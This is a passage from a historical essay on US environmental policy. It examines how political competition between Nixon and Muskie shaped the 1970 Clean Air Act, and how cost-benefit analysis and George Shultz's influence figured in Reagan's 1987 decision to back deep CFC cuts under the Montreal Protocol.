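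The EPA grew out of an effort to make government smaller. Nixon had asked a council of business executives, led by Roy Ash, how to streamline the federal bureaucracy. Ash wanted a single department for natural resources and pollution. His staff, several of whom cared about the environment, feared that such a department would favour resource development over pollution control, and they argued for a separate agency. Nixon adopted their idea and sent it to Congress on 9 July 1970 as a reorganisation plan, which would take effect unless the House or the Senate voted it down. Neither did, and the agency opened on 2 December. Senators had no bill to amend, and Nixon got roughly the agency he had proposed.

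### The Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act was an ordinary bill, so each side could propose stronger measures than the other. Under the 1967 law, states set air standards region by region, and by 1970 no state had a complete set for any pollutant. In February Nixon proposed national standards. Daniels, Follett and Davis (2020), in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, drew on White House memos, interviews and transcripts of closed committee sessions, and found that this central feature of the law came from the administration.

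Muskie at first resisted national standards. In 1968 he had told colleagues that Congress should avoid "the straitjacket of Federal standards", and by 1970 he also feared that a national standard would settle at whatever the least willing state could accept. John Sherman Cooper, a Republican on his subcommittee, eventually remarked that Muskie had rejected everything else Nixon wanted and asked whether he would at least accept this. Some participants later insisted that the Senate was moving towards national standards anyway, but Layzer and Rinfret offer some evidence against that. They describe Muskie's March bill as an attempt to make agencies carry out the 1967 law properly, and they date his request for national standards to the summer.

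In May 1970, Muskie came under attack from his own side. A study group working under the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called him the chief architect of a "disastrous" law and said he had awakened to air pollution the day after Nixon's State of the Union address. Newspapers repeated the criticism, and Muskie could no longer expect credit for a modest improvement.

His subcommittee then wrote a much stricter bill. It based national standards on health alone, regardless of cost or whether companies yet knew how to meet them. It ordered a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by 1975, while the administration had aimed for 1980. It also allowed private citizens to sue polluters and the government. The House had already passed a version close to Nixon's by 374 votes to 1, and the Senate passed the stricter bill unanimously in September.

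### Policy escalation as a game

The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian offered an explanation in a 1985 article on how environmental law became federal. As Daniels and colleagues summarise it, Nixon and Muskie were caught in a "politicians' dilemma", and the Act ended up stricter than either would have preferred. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian call this policy escalation.

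A small game shows how this could happen. Suppose each man can propose a moderate law or a strict one, and Congress, with voters watching, passes the stricter of the two proposals. Both privately prefer the moderate law, which is worth 2 points to each of them, while the strict law is worth nothing. Voters also give 6 points of credit for fighting pollution. Whoever makes the stricter proposal gets all 6, and if the proposals match, each man gets 3. The numbers are only illustrative.

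| Illustrative payoffs (Nixon, Muskie) | Muskie proposes a moderate law | Muskie proposes a strict law |
|---|---|---|
| **Nixon proposes a moderate law** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Nixon proposes a strict law** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Nixon and Muskie both propose moderate laws, each gets 2 points for a law he likes and 3 for his share of the credit, for a total of 5. If Muskie proposes a moderate law, Nixon gets 6 by proposing a strict one and 5 by matching him. If Muskie proposes a strict law, the law will be strict whatever Nixon does, so Nixon gets 3 by matching him and nothing by proposing a moderate one. Nixon does better with a strict proposal in either case. Muskie faces the same payoffs, so both propose strict laws and get 3 each, although both would rather have the moderate law and 5. They could avoid this only by agreeing to propose moderate laws, and neither could trust his rival to keep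 that promise in an election season.

The result depends on how much the credit is worth. A man who outbids a moderate rival gains the other half of the credit but loses the 2 points that the moderate law was worth to him. If the total credit falls from 6 points to 2, both men get 3 by staying moderate, and a man who breaks ranks gets only 2, so the moderate law can survive. Conditions were roughly like this in 1968, when almost nobody named pollution as a national problem and neither presidential campaign took it up. The polls of 1969 to 1971 matter to the explanation because they suggest how quickly the credit grew.

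The game fits the early months of 1970 well, when Nixon's programme pushed a reluctant Muskie towards national standards. It fits the summer less well, because Nixon had stopped bidding by then. Whitaker remembered the president telling him, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie; there's no way you can do it." Nixon wanted a position somewhere between the liberal Senate committee and its conservative counterpart in the House. The Senate kept raising its demands without a new offer from the White House, partly because of Nader and partly because other senators had their own reasons. The 1975 deadline came mainly from Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat tired of laws that promised action but set no date. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, was convinced that American industry could invent whatever the law demanded. A General Motors engineer had privately told the subcommittee's Republican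 counsel that the company could build a clean car if Congress told it to.

It is also uncertain whether the Act was stricter than Muskie wanted. It was stricter than he had wanted a year earlier, since his own bill in December 1969 still limited standards for cars to what was technically feasible. By the time the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions, he was refusing to give the carmakers more than one extra year. When an aide told him that this had killed the bill, he answered that it could die. He may have changed his mind. Daniels and colleagues trace his stance partly to experience, since he had watched the earlier laws fail and believed the car companies had lied to him. He may also have gone too far in public to retreat. Either explanation would fit his refusal, so the claim that neither man wanted the law is hard to test.

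Other explanations do not depend on the rivalry. Schroeder (1998), in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, contrasts accounts based on self-interest with the idea of a "republican moment", a rare period when so many citizens take part in politics that organised interests lose their usual influence. Laws that imposed heavy costs on industry for the benefit of the general public are an obvious candidate for such a moment. But a republican moment is compatible with competition for credit, because mass participation makes the credit valuable. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues instead that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulation and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. Those states may well have gained, but the theory does not easily explain why senators from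 the states that would lose also voted for the bill.

### What the aides told him

Three men in the administration did most to keep Nixon on this course. Ehrlichman, his chief domestic adviser, had been a land-use lawyer in Seattle and had defeated a plan for an industrial plant on an island in Puget Sound. Whitaker, a geologist who had left his job to work on Nixon's 1960 campaign, had the president's trust. Russell Train, a former tax judge, had helped found the World Wildlife Fund. He led the transition task force that told Nixon in December 1968 that unchecked pollution would eventually make the planet unfit for human life. He later chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body created by the 1970 policy act.

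All three cared about the environment, but the arguments that worked on Nixon were mostly about his own position. Ehrlichman showed him polling data and, as Whitaker recalled, made him see that staying out was "politically dangerous". When Nixon was inclined to reject the National Environmental Policy Act, Train, who had helped to devise the environmental reports, tried to persuade him to accept them. Whitaker told Nixon that Congress would override a veto just as he was preparing his own environmental offensive.

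Nixon was more reluctant to accept the Clean Air Act. He had considered a veto because of its rules for carmakers, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turn Fifty* (2020). In September 1970 Whitaker advised against fighting the Senate bill openly, because the White House would look soft on pollution and probably lose anyway. He proposed that Nixon accept the bill in public while his staff lobbied the House to weaken it. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote to the House negotiators urging them to drop the 1975 deadline and the citizen suits, but his letter became public. Another aide, Ken Cole, hoped to delay the bill until after the November election, when the president would have more freedom to act. He admitted that a delay might kill the bill, but he thought it was so bad that this hardly mattered.

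Train took the other side. He called the bill "extremely tough" in a memo to Nixon of 1 October, but warned that the administration would lose its credibility on the environment unless it embraced the bill. He also feared that the public would not realise that the basics of the bill were Nixon's own proposals. This was again an argument about credit, since Muskie stood to get the credit for what Nixon had proposed first.

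The House accepted the Senate's 1975 deadline just before the election, reversed itself afterwards, and accepted it again in December. Both chambers were almost unanimous, so a veto would have left Nixon with the same law and the blame for opposing it. He could have avoided an override with a "pocket veto", in which a president lets a bill die by leaving it unsigned after Congress has adjourned. But Congress could have started again in 1971, and even the president's budget office preferred signing the bill to repeating the process. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, publicly praised the bill before Nixon had decided, which made a pocket veto more awkward. Cooper and the committee's Democratic chairman, Jennings Randolph, went to the White House around Christmas to plead for the bill.

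Nixon signed the Act on 31 December 1970 and did not invite Muskie to the ceremony. Whitaker later told a member of Muskie's staff that the bill had slipped behind a radiator in the Oval Office, and that this had nearly become the excuse for a pocket veto. The story is second-hand, but it would fit the mood of the White House that month. Nixon's aides had persuaded him that refusing would do him more harm than agreeing, and that he could ask Congress to amend the law later.

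### The retreat

The political benefit of environmental action began to shrink almost at once. The Republicans lost House seats and several governorships in November 1970 despite the environmental programme, and Nixon told his chief of staff that the environment was "not a good political issue". Economic worries were also growing: in the surveys that recorded rising concern about pollution, the share naming unemployment rose from 7 to 24 percent over the same two years. But voters still supported clean air. In a May 1971 poll for the White House, 77 percent favoured closing factories that repeatedly broke pollution laws, and 45 percent, more than were opposed, favoured shutting polluters down even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. On that choice, Nixon still held the view he had given Ehrlichman. In April 1971 he privately told Ford executives that his views were "extremely pro-business"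 and that his administration was often fighting a delaying action.

Nixon still competed for credit on water pollution for a while. In February 1971 he proposed spending 2 billion dollars a year for three years to help cities build sewage plants, and letting citizens sue over water standards. Muskie answered with a bill costing 18 billion dollars, three times as much, which set a goal of ending all discharges of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. The Senate passed it 86 to 0. The administration thought the goals unrealistic and the burden on industry unfair, but it won only minor changes.

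By the autumn of 1972 Nixon had little left to gain by signing the water bill. Muskie's campaign had collapsed in the spring, and Nixon was far ahead of the Democratic nominee, George McGovern. He vetoed the bill on 17 October, the day Congress was due to adjourn. The Senate overrode him within two hours, by 52 votes to 12, and the House followed the next afternoon, by 247 to 23. Whitaker had correctly predicted the result of a veto. It did Nixon no visible harm, since he won in a landslide three weeks later. The members of Congress who overrode him were still competing for credit, because many of them also faced voters that November.

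After his veto failed, Nixon ordered the EPA to spend only 9 billion dollars on sewage plants, half of what Congress had authorised. Towns and states protested, and a federal court ordered the government to release the rest. In 1974 Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act to stop presidents from withholding money it had authorised.

### Two readings of his motives

Nixon's admirers give him more credit than this sequence suggests he deserves. The Nixon Foundation, which looks after his reputation, attributes the creation of the EPA partly to politics and partly to a keen awareness that every American needed a healthy, unpolluted world. Some evidence supports this. Aides noticed that he brightened when people talked about national parks, which he had visited as a child. In a campaign statement of October 1968, before the issue had any electoral value, he said that all pollution "violates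 the rights of individuals". A conservative could consistently hold that view, since it treats pollution as an injury one person does to another. Nixon also chose Ruckelshaus and Train to run the EPA, and both enforced the law.

Critics at the time saw Nixon as an opportunist. Nader's group wrote that "the environmental bandwagon is the cheapest ride in town" and that the president had paid his fare. Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) uses the line to sum him up. Nixon came close to agreeing. In 1970 he told a group of leading environmentalists that all politics is a fad, that theirs was the current one, and that they should get what they could. Train, who worked for him throughout, wrote in his memoir that Nixon's environmental initiatives before 1973 had probably been largely political, "with an eye on Muskie and on the 1972 election", and that this motive then disappeared.

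The timing favours Train's account, because Nixon's support rose and fell with the political value of the issue. But he was probably not simply pretending in 1970. Whitaker remembered him asking, while the programme was still taking shape, for a clean-up that would not cost so much that it hurt the economy. If Nixon held that view throughout, it would explain why he proposed moderate laws, signed a strict one when refusing looked dangerous, and vetoed an expensive one once refusing was safe. Years after Nixon left office, Whitaker told him that history would remember him for his domestic record, especially on the environment, and Nixon replied that he hoped this was not true.

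### Why the laws outlasted his interest

A president who tires of a regulatory law seldom needs to repeal it, because the responsible agency can keep studying the question or put off a decision. The 1967 air law failed in much this way because it had no deadlines or penalties. The senators who wrote the 1970 Act distrusted the executive branch and tried to make delay illegal.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set deadlines for both the EPA and the states. The EPA had thirty days to publish air standards, the states then had nine months to submit plans for meeting them, and the EPA had four months to approve or reject each plan. If a plan fell short, the EPA had to write one itself. Eagleton conceded that Congress might amend the dates within a few years, but thought that an open-ended law would drag on into the 1990s. Baker added that a fixed date would protect officials from lobbying, because they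 could answer that they had no power to change it.

Two subcommittee staff members, Leon Billings and Thomas Jorling, also turned permissions into duties by replacing "may" with "shall." They struck out words such as "significantly" that would have let agencies argue about what Congress meant. Jorling thought discretion always led to delay or inaction.

The drafters added the citizen suit because otherwise nobody could have made an agency act if it missed a deadline or ignored a duty. Joseph Sax, a law professor in Michigan, had been urging courts to hear environmental cases brought by ordinary people. He took the idea to Senator Philip Hart, Muskie's closest friend in the Senate. Muskie hated it, according to Billings, but had the subcommittee consider it as a favour, and Baker and Eagleton became its strongest supporters. The Act let any citizen sue a polluter for breaking the rules, or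 sue the head of the EPA for failing to do something the law required. If a plaintiff proved that the agency had missed a deadline, a judge could order it to act, whatever the president wanted.

The courts soon used this kind of power. When Ruckelshaus told a judge that Los Angeles could not possibly meet the air standards in time, the judge ordered traffic controls anyway and threatened to jail him for contempt. Ruckelshaus announced a plan to take 80 percent of the city's cars off the road, and told reporters who asked whether he was joking that it was the law. He expected the plan's absurdity to bring relief, and it did. A suit by the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had a more lasting result. The EPA had allowed states to let clean air deteriorate as far as the national limits. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that this violated the Act's stated purpose, to "protect and enhance" air quality,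 and an evenly divided Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1973.

Nixon's own appointees supplied the rest of the pressure. In May 1972 Ruckelshaus turned down the carmakers' request for an extra year to meet the 1975 deadline. He granted it the following year, after an appeals court sent the decision back to him, but set interim limits. The hardest test came after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, when saving fuel became more urgent than clean air. Early in 1974 the White House drafted thirteen amendments to weaken the Clean Air Act. They would have let officials weigh costs when setting standards and let power stations use tall chimneys to spread smoke instead of removing it. The draft also exempted energy production from the National Environmental Policy Act.

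Train was running the EPA by then. After arguing with Nixon in private, he told the *New York Times* that he strongly opposed most of the proposals and would fight them. With support from Muskie's committee, he got the package cut down before it reached Congress. He had two advantages another administrator might lack. The Senate had confirmed him by 85 votes to none, and the Watergate scandal had left Nixon too weak to dismiss a popular official easily. Ruckelshaus had been less secure a year earlier, when Nixon moved him to the FBI.

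In 1974 Congress did postpone the full limits for cars to 1977 and allowed one further year, which Train granted because he feared that the new catalytic converters might give off sulphuric acid. Carmakers still had to meet the limits, and they kept using the converters they had developed to do so. When Congress revised the Act in 1977, it wrote the Sierra Club's victory into the statute and gave the states a procedure for keeping clean air clean.

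## Cost-benefit analysis inside the White House: Reagan and the ozone layer

In 1977 Congress added a section on the ozone layer to the Clean Air Act, and the next year the EPA banned CFCs from most aerosol cans. The officials who came in with Reagan did not want another such ban. Yet in June 1987 Reagan told his negotiators to seek a 50 percent cut in CFCs worldwide. A month earlier, his economists had calculated that the first steps towards that cut would bring benefits worth about a hundred times their cost.

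If the cost-benefit analysis persuaded Reagan, an argument can change a deregulatory leader's position without a disaster at home or a rival like Muskie. The declassified papers give this idea real support. But the economists' case was strongest on the measures the Cabinet already accepted, and much weaker on the one measure that divided its members.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and can harm crops and sea life. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they were safe to use around food and people, but they also survive for 75 to 100 years and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone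 molecule, gives it up in another reaction and starts again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which destroys ozone in the same way. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory for CFCs in 1974.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which no model had predicted. Two years later the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, wrote a fact sheet for the Cabinet, now in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*. The fact sheet put the seasonal loss at 40 to 50 percent and described the cause as not yet established. Elsewhere, ground instruments in use since 1960 showed no trend in ozone, while satellites showed a decline that might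 have come from CFCs, a volcanic eruption or drifting sensors. The models agreed fairly well with one another, but above 35 kilometres they predicted much less ozone than instruments measured.

The EPA left the Antarctic ozone hole out of its risk assessment because nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it. Scientists settled the question by flying instruments into the hole in August and September 1987, but they announced their findings after governments had signed the treaty. Reagan's economists therefore used forecasts of deaths based on the older theory of ozone depletion. The hole probably still helped by drawing attention to the subject.

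### The dispute in the Cabinet

The State Department and the EPA acted before most of the Cabinet was paying attention. In November 1986 a State Department official, acting for Shultz, authorised negotiators to seek an early freeze on CFCs and halons, followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, subject to regular reviews of the science. Some other agencies had agreed, but only at staff level. The main industry group had dropped its total opposition to controls that September. A court order could also force the EPA to regulate American producers alone, which gave everyone a reason to prefer a treaty.

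Early in 1987 the sceptics tried to reopen the question. In a February memo, since published by the National Security Archive, Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified cutting production. He also complained that it might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the resistance in the Domestic Policy Council, with support from the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office and the president's science office.

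By then negotiators in Geneva had a draft. Countries would freeze CFCs at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty taking effect and cut them by 20 percent two years later. A further cut of 30 percent would follow, either after six years if a majority of members voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it. Few agencies objected to the freeze or the first cut. They disagreed mainly over the second cut and whether it should happen automatically.

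The EPA's head, Lee Thomas, had a practical argument for making the cut automatic. A panel of chemists and engineers convened by the EPA had concluded that safer substitutes were slow to appear because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were cheap. The panel thought companies could sell the substitutes within six years if regulation raised the price of CFCs enough. A cut that depended on a future vote would give companies much less reason to invest. Members might then vote against the cut because there were no substitutes, even though uncertainty about the vote had helped delay them.

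The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May but reached no decision. On 1 June Shultz wrote to its chairman, Attorney General Edwin Meese, declaring a "strong personal interest" in the treaty. He warned that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad and might lead to the worst result for American industry, new controls at home and none elsewhere. He thought companies could make the first cut with existing products, and that eight to twelve years was enough time to develop substitutes for the second. If Meese's colleagues would not agree, Shultz wanted the matter to go to Reagan at once. Meese answered the next day that he preferred to let the council finish its work.

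On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent in the chemicals and their virtual elimination. Four days later the chief American negotiator, Benedick (1987), cited the vote in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, which briefed Shultz's deputy, John Whitehead, for another inconclusive meeting on 11 June. Benedick added that West Germany and Japan had asked whether the United States was changing its mind.

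Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June. Its staff gave him a paper with ten questions, and the agencies disagreed on five of them.

| Disputed question | State and EPA position | Agencies that agreed | Agencies that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | When the US delegation judges that enough producing and consuming countries have joined | Defense, Energy, Health | Interior, Commerce, Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, science office |
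| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | Do not ask for it | Justice, Health, Energy, Trade Representative | Interior, Council on Environmental Quality, science office |
| First cut (20 percent) | Automatic unless two-thirds of members vote to stop it | Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, Health, Energy, Trade Representative; Commerce and Defense, except for one chemical | Interior, science office |
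| Second cut (30 percent) | Automatic unless two-thirds of members vote to stop it | None | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative, Commerce, Interior, science office |
| Trade limits on countries that stay out | Seek them | Justice, Interior, science office, Energy, Trade Representative, Health | Commerce, except as a last resort |

By 24 June Reagan had initialled the State and EPA position on all five questions. Most of the listed agencies sided with State and the EPA on three of them, and the Domestic Policy Council was split evenly on the first question. He went against the majority only on the second cut, so an explanation of his decision has to account for that choice.

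### The economists' calculation

Cost-benefit analysis was a favourite tool of people who wanted fewer rules. In February 1981 Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations and, where the law allowed, to go ahead only if the benefits were larger. He told the budget office to check their work. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Economists vs. Environmentalists* describes the method as a way to get the deregulatory results the administration already wanted, and the legal scholar Daniel Farber recalls the reviewing office's reputation as the place where "good regulations went to die". The Council of Economic Advisers, three economists who advise the president, shared the administration's general outlook, which gave the council's support for an ozone treaty unusual weight.

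The calculation for ozone started with a forecast of how fast the world would use CFCs without a treaty. Analysts used atmospheric models to estimate how much ozone that use would destroy, and medical studies to estimate how many extra cancers would result. EPA staff estimated, for example, that each 1 percent of ozone lost would raise deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, by 0.8 to 1.5 percent. The deaths avoided were those expected without a treaty minus those expected under one. Economists put a money value on each death avoided, reduced the value of later ones by discounting, and compared the total with the cost of replacing CFCs.

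Economists base the money value of preventing a death on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Agencies' values varied widely. According to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on federal procedure, the budget office had found rules whose value per life saved ranged from $70,000 to $132 million.

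On 15 May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, urged the Domestic Policy Council's staff to add one paragraph to their briefing (Moore 1987, *Ozone Background Paper*). He reported that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075, a benefit he valued at $1,328 billion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost about $1 billion up to 2000, and the EPA estimated that a 30 percent reduction would cost up to $4 billion. From the higher EPA figure, Moore calculated that the freeze and first cut could cost at most $13 billion in total, a benefit-cost ratio of roughly 100 to 1. A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. He gave no cost for that step but thought it "economically justified" on current knowledge, with a much smaller ratio.

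Moore's estimates were more cautious than some of the EPA's. Draft testimony in the Reagan Library's *330* (2024), a folder of Domestic Policy Council papers, estimated that a freeze alone would avoid 1.8 million deaths and cost around $200 million up to 2000, while a 50 percent cut would avoid 1.9 million deaths. The EPA assumed that CFC use would otherwise grow by 2.5 percent a year, and a different growth forecast may explain much of the gap between its estimates and Moore's. EPA officials warned that the figures were preliminary, and somebody marked up the draft heavily by hand. In both sets of estimates, nearly all the benefit comes from stopping growth, and little from the second cut.

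Moore counted only deaths, leaving out cataracts, crop damage and cancers that patients survive, which made his estimate of the benefits too low. But he also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, which may have made it too high. Hodel's best-known intervention bears on this second assumption. *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole* (Waxman, 2019) recounts how newspapers ridiculed him for reportedly suggesting that Americans could wear hats and sunscreen instead of signing a treaty. The remark was clumsy, but an economist would have to answer it, since a cheap precaution would reduce the value of a treaty. According to the economists' speaking notes for 20 May, people place a high value on going outdoors without much protection, so staying covered up would itself be a large cost.

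### The discount rate

Even a ratio of 100 to 1 is open to dispute over method, because most of the costs of controlling CFCs would fall within a few decades and most of the deaths would come much later. The paper Reagan saw refers to cancer deaths as late as 2165.

Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. A benefit worth *V* that arrives in *t* years is worth *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. If preventing a death is valued at $3 million, preventing one 60 years from now is worth about $900,000 today at a rate of 2 percent, about $160,000 at 5 percent and about $10,000 at 10 percent.

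Moore did not state the value of a life or the discount rate he used, citing only "standard assumptions". Dividing his estimated benefits by the number of deaths avoided gives about $1.34 million per death, after discounting. If the average death was 60 years away, that figure is consistent with a life valued at $4.4 million and a discount rate of 2 percent, or a life valued at $14 million and a rate of 4 percent. A rate of 10 percent would require a value of about $400 million. The budget office's general guidance at the time was 10 percent after inflation, so Moore almost certainly did not follow it, unless he assumed that the value of a life would rise very quickly.

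Testing his ratio doesn't require knowing his rate. The table shows roughly what happens if the rate rises from whatever he used while the costs stay the same. He gave no cost for the second cut, so the last column assumes it would cost another $13 billion.

| Increase in the discount rate | Freeze and first cut, deaths 60 years away on average | Freeze and first cut, deaths 100 years away | Second cut, deaths 100 years away |
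|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 to 1 | 102 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 percentage point | 56 to 1 | 38 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 points | 31 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 points | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 5 points | 5 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.06 to 1 |

The freeze and first cut pass under most of these assumptions. The second cut, the measure that divided the Cabinet, could fail if the rate rose by only 2 or 3 points. The $13 billion is a guess, and if DuPont's substitutes turned out cheap, the second cut would do much better. But nobody in the White House could have known this in May 1987, and Moore pointed out that officials would understand the costs better by the time the second cut came due.

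The choice of a low discount rate was partly ethical. Stephen DeCanio, a senior staff economist at the Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, recalls in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials recognised this at the time. Once they adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, he writes, any reasonable comparison "overwhelmingly favored regulation", so on his account the result depended on that ethical decision as well as on the arithmetic.

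Viscusi (2006), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, objects to special low discount rates for future generations because they lead to inconsistencies. If an agency discounted at 5 percent for people now alive and 1 percent for people not yet born, and one person from each group died on the same day 60 years from now, it would give the younger person's death about ten times as much weight. That is a good reason to use one rate for everybody, but it does not show that the rate should be high. A single rate of 2 percent would have comfortably supported the freeze and first cut.

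### Lead in petrol

The administration had already reversed itself on leaded petrol after calculating the costs and benefits, in a case where the discount rate hardly mattered. Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and the lead got into people's blood. In 1981 Vice President George H. W. Bush's task force on regulatory relief put the federal limits on its list of rules to reconsider, and early the next year the EPA proposed loosening them. Doctors and public health officials protested. They had evidence from a national survey, in which Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In October 1982 the EPA dropped the idea and tightened the limit for small refiners instead.

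EPA economists then examined a much larger reduction. Their final analysis, in February 1985, compared refining costs of about $600 million in 1986 with benefits of about $7.8 billion. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit came from lower blood pressure in adults, which would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The evidence on blood pressure was new, and the agency did not base its decision on it. The remaining benefits were still about three times the cost. They included around $900 million that motorists would save on maintenance, because lead corrodes engines and exhausts, and $600 million saved on treating and teaching children harmed by lead. In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

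The lead rule is in some ways better evidence than ozone that an analysis can influence policy. The benefits would begin within months, so an opponent could not make them negligible by choosing a higher discount rate, and officials did not have to satisfy allies abroad. However, the analysis did not stop the original plan to loosen the rule, which the EPA had abandoned two years earlier after a public outcry. The EPA also had new leaders from 1983. Still, the economists can fairly be credited with helping to turn a modest tightening into a near-total cut, under a president whose appointees had begun by trying to help refiners.

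### Why Reagan chose the stricter option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the strongest claim for the influence of cost-benefit analysis, arguing in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that "purely domestic" analysis drove American decisions on both the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. He argues that the United States stood to lose so much from ozone depletion that it would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. In a 2012 newspaper column, summarised in Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), he credited Reagan with recognising the value of preventing cancers.

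There is good evidence that the analysis changed minds below the president. In their notes for the 18 June meeting, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), the Council of Economic Advisers' economists began by admitting that they had doubted whether regulation was wise. They complained that environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried 'wolf'", and said they had come round only after examining the data. Because these economists had always opposed costly rules, their conclusion was far more persuasive to a deregulatory Cabinet than the same conclusion from the EPA. Benedick later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the analysis dismayed opponents of the treaty and swayed officials who had been on the sidelines.

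But State and the EPA had settled on the American position, a freeze and deep cuts, in November 1986, six months before Moore's memo, so the analysis could at most have protected an existing policy. In his letter to Meese two weeks after the memo, Shultz relied on Thomas's judgement, the risk of embarrassment abroad and the danger of controls that bound only American companies, and did not use Moore's figures. The economics may support Sunstein's claim that the country would gain by acting alone, but Reagan's officials talked about that as an outcome to avoid.

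The numbers also became vaguer as they moved up to the president. The budget office's fact sheet for the Cabinet kept the count of lives, but replaced Moore's totals with "hundreds of billions" and left out the ratio. The options paper that Reagan initialled has one paragraph on costs and benefits, with no figures. It describes the freeze and first cut as economically justified, and further reductions as indicated "in a majority of cases", depending on what officials learned later. A president who relied on that paragraph alone could easily have chosen to hold a vote before the second cut. Reagan may have heard the ratio on 18 June, since it had been in the economists' notes for the Cabinet meeting of 20 May, but their notes for 18 June describe the benefits as clear and give no figure. It is uncertain whether the economists wanted the second cut to be automatic. Benedick's briefing of 9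 June lists them as possible doubters, and the options paper does not record their view.

Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist of science, rejects Sunstein's account altogether. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he argues that cost-benefit analysis "didn't play a decisive role" and that the treaty came about despite Reagan's long resistance. He credits a coalition of scientists, the EPA, NASA, the State Department and United Nations officials, helped by accidents of timing. For instance, American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face similar limits, and the European Community gave way after Greens entered the German parliament. He also thinks Sunstein was fitting history to a political purpose, persuading Republicans to support action on climate change.

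Grundmann goes too far when he calls the use of cost-benefit analysis in this case "imaginary". Moore's memo, first published by the National Security Archive in 2024, shows that the analysis was real and reached the Cabinet. Grundmann's claim that it was not decisive is harder to refute. A coalition can explain why a strong proposal was available and had defenders, much as Kingdon would expect, but not why Reagan accepted the most contested part of the proposal when most of his Cabinet wanted something milder.

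Shultz's influence is the best single explanation for that choice. Benedick called his interventions "decisive". On the evening of 18 June Whitehead, acting for Shultz, sent the chief of staff, Howard Baker, a letter giving the department's view on every option, and Benedick believed it had a marked effect. The options Reagan initialed match the department's preferences on every question. Benedick worked for Shultz and had spent months defending the automatic cut, so he had reason to remember his own side's efforts as decisive. Still, the match on the second cut is hard to explain if Reagan was mostly following the economists or the majority of his Cabinet.

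Shultz gave Reagan more of the credit. In a newspaper article quoted in Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories*, he recalled that the president had thought it best not to argue with those who doubted the science, and to include them in an "insurance policy". This reasoning differs from Moore's. A household insures against fire because it could not bear the loss, even though insurance costs more on average than it pays out. If Reagan thought about ozone this way, the exact cost-benefit ratio would have mattered little to him, and paying a modest amount for a second cut might have seemed sensible even if the estimates were uncertain. Shultz wrote this long afterwards, while arguing for a similar policy on climate.

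The most popular explanation for Reagan's decision is his own health, but it is also the weakest. Surgeons removed a cancerous growth from his nose in the summer of 1985, about three months after the report on the Antarctic hole. Shultz suggested to documentary makers that the operation and Reagan's love of riding outdoors may have helped him see the connection. Eli Lehrer, who runs a Washington think tank, prefers the simpler theory that Reagan loved nature, according to the R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could*. Both could have made him more receptive, but neither explains why he was still undecided on 18 June 1987, nearly two years after the operation, and then chose the strictest option within a week.

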